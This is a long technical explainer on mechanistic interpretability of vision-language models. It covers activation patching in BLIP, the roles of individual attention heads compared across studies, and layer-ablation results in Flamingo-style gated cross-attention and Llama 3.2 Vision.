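As a rough illustration, suppose that cross-attention normally adds a vector one fifth as long as the state. With the noise, the added vector is as long as the state itself. If it points in an unrelated direction, rescaling the sum leaves the restored part at $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 71%, of its previous size. Repeating this for every remaining block gives:

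| State restored after layer | Blocks that still attend to the noisy image | Restored part that reaches the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2% |
| 5 | 6 | 13% |
| 9 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 71% |
| 11 | 0 | 100% |

The true percentages are unknown, and this calculation ignores self-attention and the feed-forward networks. But the last layer ranks highest wherever the model first picked up the colour, because no later layer can disturb the restored state before it reaches the decoder.

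Much the same happens in the answer decoder. Each of its 12 blocks attends to the final question states, which stay corrupted when a researcher patches only the decoder. A decoder state restored after layer 5 therefore takes in corrupted information in six more blocks. After layer 11, only the answer's probabilities remain to be computed, and they depend only on the state at the position where the decoder predicts the next token. For a one-token answer, restoring that state gives a score of 1 by definition, so a high score in the last decoder layer is not evidence about how BLIP works.

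This may also explain why patching worked in three decoder layers but only one layer of the question encoder. The question encoder rescales its final states, so even corrupted states have about the usual length, unlike the noisy image-patch embeddings. Each decoder block would then add less damage, and a restored state could persist through a few more blocks.

The decoder results are also harder to interpret because Palit and colleagues say the vertical axis of their heat maps lists the question tokens, but the decoder's states belong to the answer and its opening marker. The researchers don't explain which decoder state goes with which question token.

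### A patch that would separate the two explanations

To find out whether the early layers use the image, a researcher must restore their states and also keep the later layers from attending to the corrupted image. With the cows, the experiment could go like this:

1. Run BLIP on the white cow with the question "What colour is the cow?"
2. After block 5, overwrite the states of all eight question tokens with those from the run on the brown cow.
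3. In blocks 6 to 11, replace the output of cross-attention with its average over many photographs, so that these blocks add nothing specific to either cow.

If BLIP answers "brown", the question states already contained the colour after block 5, so the image had an effect before the last layer. If the probability of "brown" stays low, the model needs image information that enters later. Repeating the test from other blocks would show how early the colour is available.

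The third step is needed to tell the two explanations apart. If the later blocks attend to the white cow as usual, the model could answer "white" either because the early blocks collected no colour or because the later blocks overrode the colour they collected. Getting "brown" with the averaged output and "white" with the normal output would be good evidence that the later blocks override the earlier ones.

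The equivalent test in the decoder restores its state after layer 5 and replaces the cross-attention output in later layers with an average over many colour questions and photographs. If the answer is still "brown", the decoder had already retrieved the colour from the question states by the end of layer 5.

Palit and colleagues suggest restoring the clean image at several points at once. The choice of points matters, because restoring all the question states after block 5 and also giving every later block the clean image would reproduce the clean run.

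### Patching one module at a time

Golovanevsky and colleagues' 2025 experiments partly settle the question. They used the same BLIP model to compare their results with the earlier ones. They patched the outputs of self-attention, cross-attention and the feed-forward network separately, rather than patching a whole state, at each word and layer of the question encoder. In some runs they corrupted the image, using either noise or semantic image pairs such as the puppy and the goat, and in others they corrupted the question.

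Besides SVO-Probes, the researchers used MIT-States, which contains photographs of objects in different conditions, such as modern and ancient buildings, and a collection of small grey photographs of faces showing emotions. Every question offered a right and a wrong option, so the right answer is always a word in the question, unlike in "What colour is the cow?". This lets researchers examine what happens at that word.

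From each dataset they took 500 questions that BLIP answered correctly. The right option came first in half of them, so a preference for either position couldn't distort the results. BLIP's overall accuracy was 66.1% on the faces and 44.6% on MIT-States, counting only answers that matched exactly, including capital letters and word endings.

Patching the feed-forward networks had an effect in the early and middle layers with semantic image pairs, but only the last layer stood out with noise. The model and dataset were the same, so the type of corruption must account for much of the difference. It probably also accounts for much of Palit and colleagues' result, although they patched whole states and used different questions.

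BLIP's layout suggests why image pairs would give different results from noise. The patch embeddings of a goat image have normal lengths, so each later block disturbs a restored state less than it would with noise. The later blocks still attend to the wrong animal, but restoring states in the middle layers had an effect anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the image is irrelevant until the last layer.

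An effect in the feed-forward network of block 6 means that relevant image information had arrived by then, but it could have entered through the cross-attention of any block from 0 to 6.

The heat maps, which had words down the side and layers across the top, also differed in shape. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe long horizontal regions for the feed-forward networks, where the same word mattered over many layers. For self-attention, they describe vertical regions, where many words mattered in the same layer. This makes sense because only self-attention moves information between words. The shapes were similar whether the researchers used pairs to change the image or changed the question, but clearly different when they used noise.

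### Layer 3 and the answer word

When the researchers corrupted the question by replacing both options, patching cross-attention had a concentrated effect at the position of the right answer in layer 3. For example, the clean question might offer "happy" and "angry" and the corrupted one "sad" and "neutral", with the same photograph in both runs. The patch takes the layer 3 cross-attention output at "happy", which carries information from the face, and inserts it at "sad" in the corrupted run. BLIP is then more likely to answer "happy", even though the corrupted question doesn't contain that word.

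In the cross-attention formula, the keys and values come from the image, so they are the same in both runs. The two outputs can differ only because the queries differ, which they do because the words differ. The patch must therefore work by restoring the attention pattern over the image that "happy" produced. This is causal evidence that a word in the question can direct what information BLIP takes from the image. Patching between two photographs with the same question can't isolate this effect, because the values change too.

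It is less clear what information the restored vector carries to the later layers. It might indicate that the face matches the word "happy". But if "happy" and "sad" always attend to different parts of a face, the vector might only indicate which word used to be there. A useful control would be to patch the cross-attention output at the wrong option, "angry". If this made the answer "angry" more likely by the same amount, the vector would mainly identify the word and contain little information about whether it fits the picture.

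Patching cross-attention after corrupting the question restored more of the right answer's probability on MIT-States than on the other datasets. Golovanevsky and colleagues suggest this is because the options in MIT-States are easier to tell apart. A modern building looks very different from an ancient one, but even a person can struggle to choose between "woman" and "girl" in SVO-Probes.

### Conflicting accounts of the 2023 experiment

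Golovanevsky and colleagues (2025) write that the earlier patching work on BLIP focused on the feed-forward layers (MLPs) in the decoder. They conclude that this work gives no insight into how models combine image and text, because that happens in the question encoder. In an earlier version of the paper, they also write that Palit and colleagues did not investigate the question encoder.

This doesn't match the 2023 paper. Palit and colleagues describe overwriting individual states in the question encoder first and then repeating the procedure in the decoder. They show heat maps for both, and their finding about layer 11 concerns the question encoder. They also don't mention restricting the patches to feed-forward layers. They never patched cross-attention by itself, so that part of the criticism holds. Since they replaced whole states, their results can't show whether a layer's effect came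 from its cross-attention, its self-attention, its feed-forward network, or an earlier layer.

Vedant Palit is an author of both papers, so the later description may reflect details of the code that the first paper leaves out. The term "MLP" could also come from a code label for the last step in each block, which adds the feed-forward network's output to the existing state. A tool that saves the result of this step saves the complete state, even if the step is labeled as part of the MLP. That would explain the mention of feed-forward layers, but not the claim that the study covered only the decoder.

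### What the answer decoder contributes

Li and colleagues trained BLIP to generate VQA answers as text, using the dataset's answers as targets. Some earlier systems instead chose each answer from a fixed set of classes.

Generating a one-token answer such as "brown" is simpler than the decoder's 12 layers suggest. The decoder starts with a single marker, so its self-attention puts all its weight on that marker, and only cross-attention can bring in new information.

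It is an open question how much this leaves for the decoder to do. At one extreme, the question encoder has already determined that the answer is "brown", and the decoder only has to produce the word. At the other, the question states encode the colours of the cow, the grass and the sky, along with which one is being asked about, and the decoder selects the right colour. A probe could test whether the final states also encode the colour of the grass when the question is about the cow, and an intervention could test whether the decoder uses that information.

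The decoder may also favour common answers. If a researcher gave it the average question states from many colour questions, its output would show which colour it produces without information about a particular photograph. This would help interpret Palit and colleagues' scores, because a patch that only returned the decoder to its default answer would look like a success whenever that answer was right.

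On COCO-QA, BLIP can get an answer right but word it differently from the dataset, writing "3" instead of "three". The decoder writes the digits, but Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole model on the answers, so the question encoder's output may already favour "3". The test scores can't show which component is responsible.

The only direct evidence about the decoder comes from the results for layers 9 to 11, which depend on noise and have an unclear token axis. Golovanevsky and colleagues patched only the question encoder. Neither group tested the decoder with semantic image pairs, patched its cross-attention separately or measured which question tokens it depends on.

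These experiments would be small. With a one-token answer, the decoder has one state per layer, so patching all of them takes 12 runs per question, compared with 96 for the question encoder. Replacing the final question states one at a time takes another eight runs. Each patching experiment that Golovanevsky and colleagues ran on BLIP took 10 to 12 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

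## What individual attention heads do

After patching whole modules, Golovanevsky and colleagues patched BLIP's cross-attention heads one at a time. Three heads repeatedly had an effect, and one of them, in layer 3, seems to link a word to the part of the image it names. They ran a similar experiment on LLaVA's self-attention heads, found none that link words to image regions, and concluded that cross-attention and self-attention differ in this respect. Other researchers have since found heads in several self-attention models that locate the object a question refers to.

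### Selecting heads across three tasks

The experiment reused the two-option questions, semantic image pairs and replaced options from the module-level patching. For MIT-States, Golovanevsky and colleagues took both options from one category (colour, shape or texture) and used word vectors to check that they weren't near-synonyms. For the faces, they paired emotions from different groups, such as positive and negative. BLIP identified only five of the seven emotions in that dataset, so the face results cover those five.

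This time, they copied one head's output at the position of the right answer from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured the change in the logit difference between the options. They used three datasets and two types of corruption, so each head has six scores.

Labels such as L3.H0 give the layer and the head, both counted from 0. One of the three BLIP heads is L0.H11, so this version of BLIP must have at least 12 heads per text layer, as BERT does, rather than the default of eight in Hugging Face's library. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, it would have 144 cross-attention heads.

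Golovanevsky and colleagues call a head universal if its effect is consistently two standard deviations above the average, regardless of the task or the type of corruption. Only L3.H0 fully meets this definition. L5.H3 meets the threshold in all three datasets when the image changes but not when the question does, and L0.H11 meets it only when the question changes.

A cutoff of two standard deviations will select a few heads from almost any set of scores. If the scores were normally distributed, about 2.3% of heads would exceed it, or about three of BLIP's 144. The same heads pass in all three datasets, which is stronger evidence. If the datasets gave unrelated rankings, the chance of even one head passing in all three would be below 0.2%. But a head that adds unusually long vectors to the hidden state may score high on any task, which could also explain why the rankings agree.

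The effects are small. Golovanevsky and colleagues report that the largest in BLIP are 20% for corrupted images and 6% for corrupted questions, which presumably means logit differences of 0.20 and 0.06. A change of 0.20 multiplies the odds of the right option over the wrong one by about 1.22. The two corruptions may do different amounts of damage, and the researchers didn't divide the effects by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. The larger figure therefore doesn't show that BLIP relies more on the image than on the text, although the researchers take it as a sign that it does. They also didn't patch all three heads at once, so it's unclear how much of the image's influence these heads account for.

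### Three cross-attention heads in BLIP

Golovanevsky and colleagues plotted each head's attention from the correct answer to the image patches. Outlier patches dominate the map averaged over all heads, but the maps for the three heads look different.

| Head | When patching has a consistent effect | Where the right answer's attention goes |
|---|---|---|
| L3.H0 | When the image or the question changes | To the object that the word names; for emotions, to the mouth |
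| L5.H3 | Only when the image changes | Away from the object and towards outlier patches; for faces, away from outlier patches |
| L0.H11 | Only when the question changes | Away from outlier patches and evenly over the others |

The researchers call L3.H0 an object detector, and patching gives this some causal support. The head has an effect when only the question changes, so its output must depend on the word, as the output of layer 3 as a whole did. But the attention maps show only the correct option. If the word "happy" also drew attention to the mouth of an angry face, L3.H0 would be finding the part of the face that matters for any emotion, and another part of the model would have to choose between the options. Plotting the wrong option too would help to settle whether this happens.

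L5.H3 is called an object suppression head because its attention avoids the animal or building in question, but it may still pick up information about that object. Darcet and colleagues found that outlier patches in other image encoders store information about the whole image. If BLIP's outliers do the same, L5.H3 may be collecting a summary of the scene that includes the puppy. This fits the patching result: copying the head's output from the puppy photograph into the goat run makes "puppy" more likely, so the output must contain something that differs between the photographs. Copying only the value vectors of the outlier patches could test whether that information comes from them.

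The description of L0.H11 is hard to reconcile with the patching results. If the head spread its weight evenly over the ordinary patches for every word, it would add the same vector at "happy" as at "sad" when both runs used the same photograph, and patching it would change nothing. With two different photographs, it would add two different averages, so patching could change the answer. Golovanevsky and colleagues found the opposite. Patching the head had an effect when the question changed, but no notable effect when the image did. The head's weights must therefore vary with the word in a way that isn't obvious from the heat maps. The researchers describe the head's role as filtering out irrelevant visual information, but its output may mostly give later layers information about which word is in the question.

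These problems arise because patching shows only that a head's output affects the answer, and the map shows only where its attention goes. Neither shows that the visible pattern produces the effect. Golovanevsky and colleagues acknowledge that attention is not necessarily a faithful explanation. Their case would be stronger if they had changed the pattern itself, for example by blocking L3.H0 from attending to the puppy's patches and, separately, to the same number of grass patches, then comparing the results.

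### The comparison with LLaVA

In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, patching heads at the right answer had almost no effect (the largest average was 0.016). Golovanevsky and colleagues therefore patched at "Assistant:", the marker after the question where the model begins its reply, and got effects of up to 0.4, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5. Seven heads passed the cutoff for both kinds of corruption. In their attention maps from "Assistant:", all seven mainly reduced the attention on outlier patches, as L0.H11 does in BLIP. They conclude from this that cross-attention heads perform image grounding (linking a word to the image region it refers to) while self-attention heads do not. They also cite a 2022 study of small models by Ilinykh and Dobnik that found the same contrast.

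The comparison leaves out the LLaVA heads most likely to provide evidence against it. The published version lists another 12 heads that passed only when the image changed. These respond to what is in the picture, so they are an obvious place to look for grounding. However, the researchers describe the function of only the other seven, although in BLIP they did describe the head that passed only for images.

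The list of LLaVA heads also differs between the preprint of Golovanevsky and colleagues and the published version. Each names seven universal heads, but only three heads appear in both lists. In the published version, one head is L28.H2 in the text but L28.H7 in the table, and the table lists L16.H24 twice. These discrepancies weaken the claim about self-attention, which depends on what these particular heads do.

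Both versions name the same three BLIP heads in the text, but the preprint's summary table leaves out L5.H3. The preprint says BLIP has no image-specific heads, probably because its separate streams encourage text-specific learning. The published version includes L5.H3 in the table and says BLIP has exactly one head of each type, again probably because of its separate streams. There is little evidence for the separate-streams explanation, since it fits both tables equally well.

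BLIP's low accuracy makes it less clear what the heads do. Its exact-match score on SVO-Probes was 16.1%, compared with 40.9% for LLaVA, which also did better on the faces (79.3%) and on MIT-States (67.8%). Picking one of the two options at random would be right half the time, so on SVO-Probes BLIP must often have written neither option in the expected form. The researchers patched only questions that BLIP got right, but on a dataset this hard some of those answers may have been lucky guesses. If so, the heads could simply make a particular option word more likely, whether or not the model recognised what was in the photograph.

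Finally, this comparison uses only one model of each design, and the two models differ in more than their attention. LLaVA-1.5's language model has about 7 billion parameters and was trained on text long before it received images. BLIP's text network is far smaller, and its cross-attention layers have only attended to images or to question states that contain image information. Training also changed BLIP's image encoder, whereas LLaVA's stayed frozen. Any of these differences could explain why one model has a head like L3.H0 and the other seems not to.

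### Retrieval heads in self-attention models

In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for grounding heads by giving a model a photograph and a description, such as "the man in the red shirt", and requiring it to write the coordinates of a box around that person. An answer usually counts as correct if the area its box shares with the true box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together.

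The true box shows which image tokens a head should attend to. Park and colleagues give head $h$ the score

$$s_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|O_n|}\sum_{t\in O_n}\sum_{j\in B_n}\alpha^h_{tj}$$

where $O_n$ is the set of output tokens for example $n$, $B_n$ the set of image tokens that overlap the true box, and $\alpha^h_{tj}$ the weight that output token $t$ puts on image token $j$. A head that always put a quarter of its attention inside the box would score 0.25.

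A high score is only a correlation, so the researchers blocked the 20 highest-scoring heads, which they call visual retrieval heads, and measured how often the model still found the object. These heads make up between 1.7% and 2.6% of all heads, depending on the model. Blocking them lowered accuracy by as much as 80 percentage points, while blocking 20 random heads had little effect. The models still wrote coordinates in the right format but put the boxes in the wrong places, so blocking the heads had not caused a general failure in writing.

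The 80-point drop is a maximum. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* reports the same maximum for four models, and the longer version extends the tests to 11 models and five photo datasets. Park and colleagues report that accuracy fell a lot for every combination of model and dataset.

They also compared eight ways of scoring heads, which differed in three choices. It made little difference whether they added up the attention inside the box or only checked whether the most attended token was there, or how they combined scores across examples. The third choice was whether to measure attention from the output tokens or from the words of the prompt, and removing the heads found using output tokens did far more damage. This matters for the claim about LLaVA, because Golovanevsky and colleagues examined attention only from two places in the prompt, the right answer and "Assistant:".

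Park and colleagues selected the heads using boxes alone, but blocking them also hurt performance on questions about attributes, counting, spatial relations and visual mathematics. Heads found in one model were also critical in another with a different image encoder and different training, provided both used the same language model. This suggests that the ability depends heavily on the language model's own heads. BLIP is different because its developers inserted new cross-attention layers into BERT, and those layers had no earlier text-only role.

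### Gaze heads and steering

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, tested whether a few heads can control which part of an image a model describes. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-8B, a self-attention model with 1,152 heads, and used strips of six comic panels because the panels have clear borders and a fixed order. They asked the model what was happening in each panel in turn and recorded how much attention each head put on each panel from the last token of the prompt. If $A_{k,k}$ is a head's attention on panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, the head's gaze score is

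$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

A head scores 0.6 if it puts 60% of its attention on whichever panel the question is about, but only 0.1 if it puts 60% on the first panel every time. The highest-scoring heads are mostly in layers 20 to 28 of 36. When the model described the whole strip without being asked about a particular panel, the attention of the top 100 heads moved from panel to panel along with the text.

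Gandikota and Bau then forced these heads to attend to one chosen panel and asked a general question about the strip. In 83.1% of 3,000 trials, the answer described the chosen panel. Picking a panel at random would succeed 16.7% of the time, and forcing 100 other heads succeeded 14.6% of the time. Forcing only the top five heads succeeded 36% of the time, while forcing all 1,152 heads produced nonsense answers. When they moved the target to a new panel every 50 tokens, the order in which the model described the panels had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the order of the targets.

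Another language model, Claude Sonnet, judged which panel each answer described. The method also worked on ordinary photographs, which makes it less likely that the heads only follow the layout of comic strips. Gandikota and Bau directed the heads to the bounding box of an object in COCO photographs and asked the model what was there. The model named the right type of object 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% when they directed other heads instead.

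Neither of these studies fits a general rule that self-attention heads do not ground words in images. The gaze results do, however, give the rule some support for LLaVA:

| Model | Highest success rate with gaze heads | With other heads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.1% | 14.6% |
| Ovis1.5-8B | 68.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.2% | 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 62.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 39.0% | 13.8% |
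| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 35.3% | 26.7% |
| Bunny-3B | 8.3% | 0.0% |

Gandikota and Bau conclude that the LLaVA models and Bunny have no comparable set of heads, although 39.0% is well above chance. Self-attention can't explain the difference, since all seven models use it, so Gandikota and Bau suggest that the image encoder does. Developers trained the encoder together with the language model in the models that responded well, but kept it frozen in the LLaVA models and Bunny. Bunny and Ovis start from the same encoder, and only Ovis's developers trained it further. The two models also differ in other ways, so Gandikota and Bau present this explanation as a hypothesis. If it is right, it could also explain the contrast between BLIP and LLaVA, since BLIP's developers trained its encoder.

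Image resolution could also be a factor. LLaVA-1.5 divides its input into a 24 by 24 grid, so each panel in a strip of six is only about four columns wide. If the model can barely distinguish the panels, it would be difficult to steer between them regardless of what its heads do.

### Why testing one head at a time can miss them

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) asked ten self-attention models, including LLaVA-1.5, to name the main object in a photograph. They used 200 COCO photographs that the model named correctly. To cut one head off from the image, they replaced the keys and values it receives from the image with average ones. Cutting off a single head had surprisingly little effect in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. In 80% of cases, no single head accounted for more than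 5% of the answer's logit.

Disabling a single attention head may have little effect because many heads carry the information together, with some acting as backups for others. For example, if heads A and B can each supply the word "dog", the answer's score stays at 1 when either one is disabled and falls to 0 only when both are. Disabling one head at a time would therefore make both seem useless.

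Kim and colleagues' solution, head attribution, disables many random combinations of heads and records the answer's logit each time. It then fits a linear model

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^{\top}\theta + b$$

in which each entry of $x$ is 1 if a head is working and 0 if it is disabled. The entries of $\theta$ estimate how much each head contributes. In the example, the four combinations give scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the best fit assigns 0.5 to each head. The method therefore detects both heads, although a sum of separate contributions can't represent the fact that either one is enough. For real models, the linear formula explained more than 77% of the variation in the logit on average.

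To check the estimates, the researchers disabled all heads and then switched them back on in order of estimated importance until the model recovered 80% of the original logit. Ranking heads by head attribution required fewer heads than ranking them by single-head effects or by attention to the image. Removing the answer took far more heads than restoring it, as one would expect if some heads duplicate the work of others. This difference grew with model size.

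A head's total attention to the image did not correlate significantly with its contribution. In the LLaVA models, heads in early layers attended strongly to the image but contributed little. Attention was more informative for individual image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, the correlation between the attention a token received and its contribution was 0.70.

Kim and colleagues found that in LLaVA-1.5, image information went mainly to the final tokens of the prompt, including "ASSISTANT", and hardly at all to the words of the question. Letting only three of those final tokens receive image information preserved 97.7% of the logit that the most important heads produced. This explains why patching at the answer word had so little effect in LLaVA in the comparison with BLIP. Most of the contributing image tokens were on the main object, with a few in the background. This contradicts another part of the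 comparison, because LLaVA's heads must collect information from the object's location and not only keep attention off outlier patches.

Golovanevsky and colleagues inserted clean outputs instead of disabling heads, so a backup head could not hide an effect in quite the same way. Inserting one head's output can still fail if the answer requires several heads at once. If 50 heads each supply a small share of the evidence for "puppy", restoring one hardly changes the logits while the other 49 still supply evidence for "goat". A cutoff of two standard deviations then selects only the heads with the largest shares, even if the others matter more in total.

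### Comparing chosen heads with random ones

Park and colleagues compared their heads with random heads, as did Gandikota and Bau. According to *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, October 2026), each used a single random set. That paper tests both kinds of head on Qwen3-VL-8B against many random sets drawn from the same layers.

They varied three things when scoring the heads. The question either gave a panel's position or described an object ("Find the truck."). They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the words of the answer. The images were comic strips or strips of COCO photographs. They took the 100 highest-scoring heads from each of the 12 resulting settings. When they split the same data into random halves, the two top-100 lists shared 96 to 99 heads. Changing the images left a median of 84 heads in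 common, changing the type of question left 55, and changing the source of the attention left 49. The top 20 gaze heads and the top 20 heads from a version of the retrieval heads had only two in common. Which heads count as a model's visual heads therefore depends a good deal on how a researcher looks for them.

Kadir and Sonntag then tested whether the model depends on the heads. They gave the model an ImageNet photograph with four possible labels and blocked the 100 heads from attending to any of the image. To account for general damage, they subtracted the drop on photographs that matched none of the labels. In a separate test, they gave the model four photographs in a grid and blocked the heads from attending to one photograph at a time. They compared the probability of the right label after blocking its photograph with the probability after blocking another one.

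The steering test forced the heads to attend either to the photograph with the right answer or to a wrong photograph, and measured how much the right answer's probability differed between the two cases.

| Setting | Need, single photograph | Need, grid (maximum 0.716) | Steering | Steering, average random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze heads: position, last token, comics | −0.009 | 0.004 | −0.003 | −0.039 |
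| Retrieval heads: description, answer words, COCO | 0.010 | 0.181 | 0.102 | 0.084 |
| Description, question words, COCO | 0.126 | 0.333 | 0.148 | 0.147 |

Heads that attend to the right place from the words of the question were the most necessary. For the last row, 250 random sets averaged −0.001 on the single photograph with a standard deviation of 0.007, so the chosen set was about 19 standard deviations above them. Many random sets are needed for such a comparison because the p-value comes from the chosen set's rank. With $R$ random sets, of which $b$ score at least as high, it is

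$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}$$

With 20 random sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.048, which would not be significant after correcting for the 12 settings tested. With 250 sets, the lowest possible p-value is 0.004, or 0.048 after the correction.

The 100 heads that attended most to the image scored −0.002, so the model barely needed them for this task. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that attention to the image poorly predicts a head's importance. Even the most necessary heads weren't essential for naming a single object, since blocking them only lowered the probability of the right label from 0.995 to 0.883. Information from the image can therefore reach the answer by many other routes.

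In their own setting, the retrieval heads did poorly with a single photograph, where the COCO set did not beat every one of its random sets, but they did well in the grid. This difference would make sense if these heads matter most when the model has to find the right object among several. On five other models, every set chosen from the words of the question or answer was more necessary than its random set, though Kadir and Sonntag used only one random set for each.

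In steering, however, no chosen set of heads did better than random sets from the same layers. Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a single random set is an unreliable baseline. On another collection of tasks, a random set achieved 73% of the gaze heads' effect.

This doesn't refute Gandikota and Bau's result, because the tests differ. They asked a model to describe a comic panel freely, while Kadir and Sonntag measured the probabilities of answer letters. Both steered the heads' attention extremely strongly. In a self-attention model, a very large bonus for the chosen image tokens leaves almost no attention for the text in those heads. Losing the text may disrupt the model differently depending on which heads are steered, which could explain why the random sets differ so much. In a small trial with weaker steering, several chosen sets seemed to do better than random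 ones.

### Tests still to run on cross-attention heads

Among the models discussed individually in these experiments, only BLIP has cross-attention heads. The other models that Kim and colleagues, Gandikota and Bau, and Kadir and Sonntag name all combine image and text through self-attention. Park and colleagues group their 11 models by language model and report no main result about a separate cross-attention module.

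| Test | Self-attention heads | Cross-attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Patch one head at a time | Golovanevsky and colleagues (LLaVA-1.5) | Golovanevsky and colleagues (BLIP) |
| Block the heads that attend to the right region | Park and colleagues; Kadir and Sonntag | Not in these studies |
| Force heads to attend to a chosen region | Gandikota and Bau; Kadir and Sonntag | Not in these studies |
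| Disable many combinations of heads | Kim and colleagues | Not in these studies |
| Compare with many random sets | Kadir and Sonntag | Not in these studies |

BLIP would be a convenient model for these experiments because its cross-attention softmax covers only the image, so forcing a head towards one region takes no weight away from the text. A researcher could ask the model "What colour is the cow?", make L3.H0 attend to the grass at the word "cow", and see whether "green" becomes more likely. Repeating this with L5.H3 and L0.H11 would show whether the three heads have different functions.

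With 144 heads, random controls also take little compute. The three universal heads are in different layers, each with 11 other heads, so there are 11 × 11 × 11, or 1,331, ways to replace each universal head with another from the same layer. That is few enough to test every set instead of a sample. L3.H0 alone can be compared with only 11 other heads in its layer, so even if it ranked first, the rank p-value would be 1/12, or about 0.08. Showing that this head is special would require repeating the comparison on new questions or including heads in other layers.

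## Which layers carry the image into a large language model

BLIP's question encoder attends to the image in all 12 of its blocks. Large language models often have 32 layers or more, and the image matters more in some layers than in others. Researchers who know which layers matter can narrow their search for the attention heads that use the image, and developers can save computation by leaving the image out of the other layers.

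### What the gate does

Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, added images to a language model without changing any of the weights it had learned from text. They inserted new blocks between the model's layers and trained those instead. Flamingo first condenses each image into 64 vectors, $P$, using learned queries much as BLIP-2's Q-Former does. Each new block then changes the text states $T$ in two steps:

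$$T' = T + \tanh(\alpha)\,\text{CrossAttn}(T, P)$$
$$T'' = T' + \tanh(\beta)\,\text{FFN}(T')$$

Every block learns its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The gates are $\tanh(\alpha)$ and $\tanh(\beta)$, which always lie between −1 and 1.

Both numbers start at 0, and $\tanh(0) = 0$, so each new block initially passes on the text states unchanged and the model behaves exactly like the original language model. Alayrac and colleagues report that this made training more stable and improved the final results.

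A block that adds nothing can still learn. The derivative of $T'$ with respect to $\alpha$ is

$$\left(1 - \tanh^2(\alpha)\right)\text{CrossAttn}(T, P)$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the derivative of the gated output with respect to $\alpha$ equals the full cross-attention output, so the first training step can move the gate. The derivatives with respect to the cross-attention weights contain the factor $\tanh(\alpha)$, which is zero at first, so those weights start to learn only after the gate has opened slightly.

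If a researcher closes every gate after training, each block again passes on its input unchanged, so the original layers receive the same states as they would without the image. The model then gives the same output as the text-only model, provided that its original weights stayed frozen and the text contains no tokens added during training, such as the one Flamingo uses to mark the end of a passage.

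According to Palacios and colleagues, Llama 3.2 Vision meets the condition on the weights. Meta first trained the image encoder and the cross-attention layers alongside a frozen Llama 3.1. It then swapped in the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 and again trained only the image side. Closing the gates should therefore recover that instruction-following model. LLaVA has no such baseline because its developers fine-tuned the language model together with the connector.

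Gate values alone are not enough to rank the layers, because each layer adds its cross-attention output multiplied by its gate. A layer with a gate of 0.1 and an output of length 20 adds a vector of length 2, twice as long as the vector added by a layer with a gate of 0.5 and an output of length 2. Halving a gate and doubling the last weight matrix of the cross-attention, which comes just before the gate, would not change the model's behaviour. Alayrac and colleagues found that the gates moved away from zero in every layer during training, but they caution that the size of the outputs before the gate may vary with depth.

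A gate's value shows for certain whether its layer carries image information only when it is exactly zero, because then the layer adds nothing. To compare the other layers, a researcher can measure the length of the gated output relative to the hidden state. But a long vector may have no effect on later layers, so it is better to set one gate to zero at a time and check whether the answer changes.

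### Switching off cross-attention in Llama 3.2 Vision

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes adding a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer of the language model. These layers add about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter language model. The 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision uses the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which has 80 layers, so the vision model should have 20 cross-attention layers.

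Attention maps help little in ranking the cross-attention layers, because Lee and colleagues found that the attention pattern in the 11-billion-parameter version is much the same from one layer to the next. Palacios and colleagues instead switched off layers in the 90-billion-parameter version, without retraining it, and measured its scores as percentages of the complete model's.

| Active cross-attention layers | Number active | Multiple choice | Open-ended questions | Spatial questions (CV-Bench) | Overall |
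|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 10 and 65 | 11 | 108.5 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 103.5 |
| All others | 9 | 34.0 | 45.0 | 50.5 | 39.5 |
| Between 15 and 65 | 10 | 104.1 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 99.8 |
| All others | 10 | 38.4 | 48.0 | 50.1 | 44.6 |

The calculated number of active layers assumes that the ranges refer to all 100 layers, 80 original and 20 inserted. If they refer only to the original layers, the range from 10 to 65 contains 14 cross-attention layers and leaves out 6, and the range from 15 to 65 contains 13 and leaves out 7. Under the 100-layer numbering, the range from 15 to 65 contains 10 cross-attention layers and leaves out 10, so the number of layers can't explain the difference between 99.8% and 44.6%. However, the 44.6% covers only five of the seven benchmarks, because results for the English and Chinese versions of MMBench are missing.

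The gain behind the overall score of 103.5% comes entirely from multiple-choice questions, while scores on open-ended and spatial questions fell by about 3%. Part of the gain may reflect the form of the answers rather than harm done by the outer layers. In the same evaluation, the complete model scored 0 on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions on which the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 scored 81.6. This suggests that the scoring software often marked answers wrong because of their form. POPE isn't among the seven benchmarks, but a similar problem could have lowered the complete model's scores on some of them.

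The outer layers' 39.5% also overstates how much they tell the model about the image, because a model can guess some answers without seeing it. Palacios and colleagues tested their self-attention models with no image, and by the same average, five of them kept 45% to 52% of their usual scores on these seven benchmarks. Used alone, the outer cross-attention layers in Llama 3.2 Vision therefore seem to give the model almost no useful information about the image.

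The late layers may still draw on the image in normal use. During training, they received text states that already contained image information from earlier layers. When the middle layers are off, the late ones get unfamiliar input and may be unable to use what they retrieve. There is stronger evidence that the middle layers are sufficient, since the model does nearly as well or better without the two earliest cross-attention layers and the last several. But these middle layers span more than half of the network, so the results don't identify a small group.

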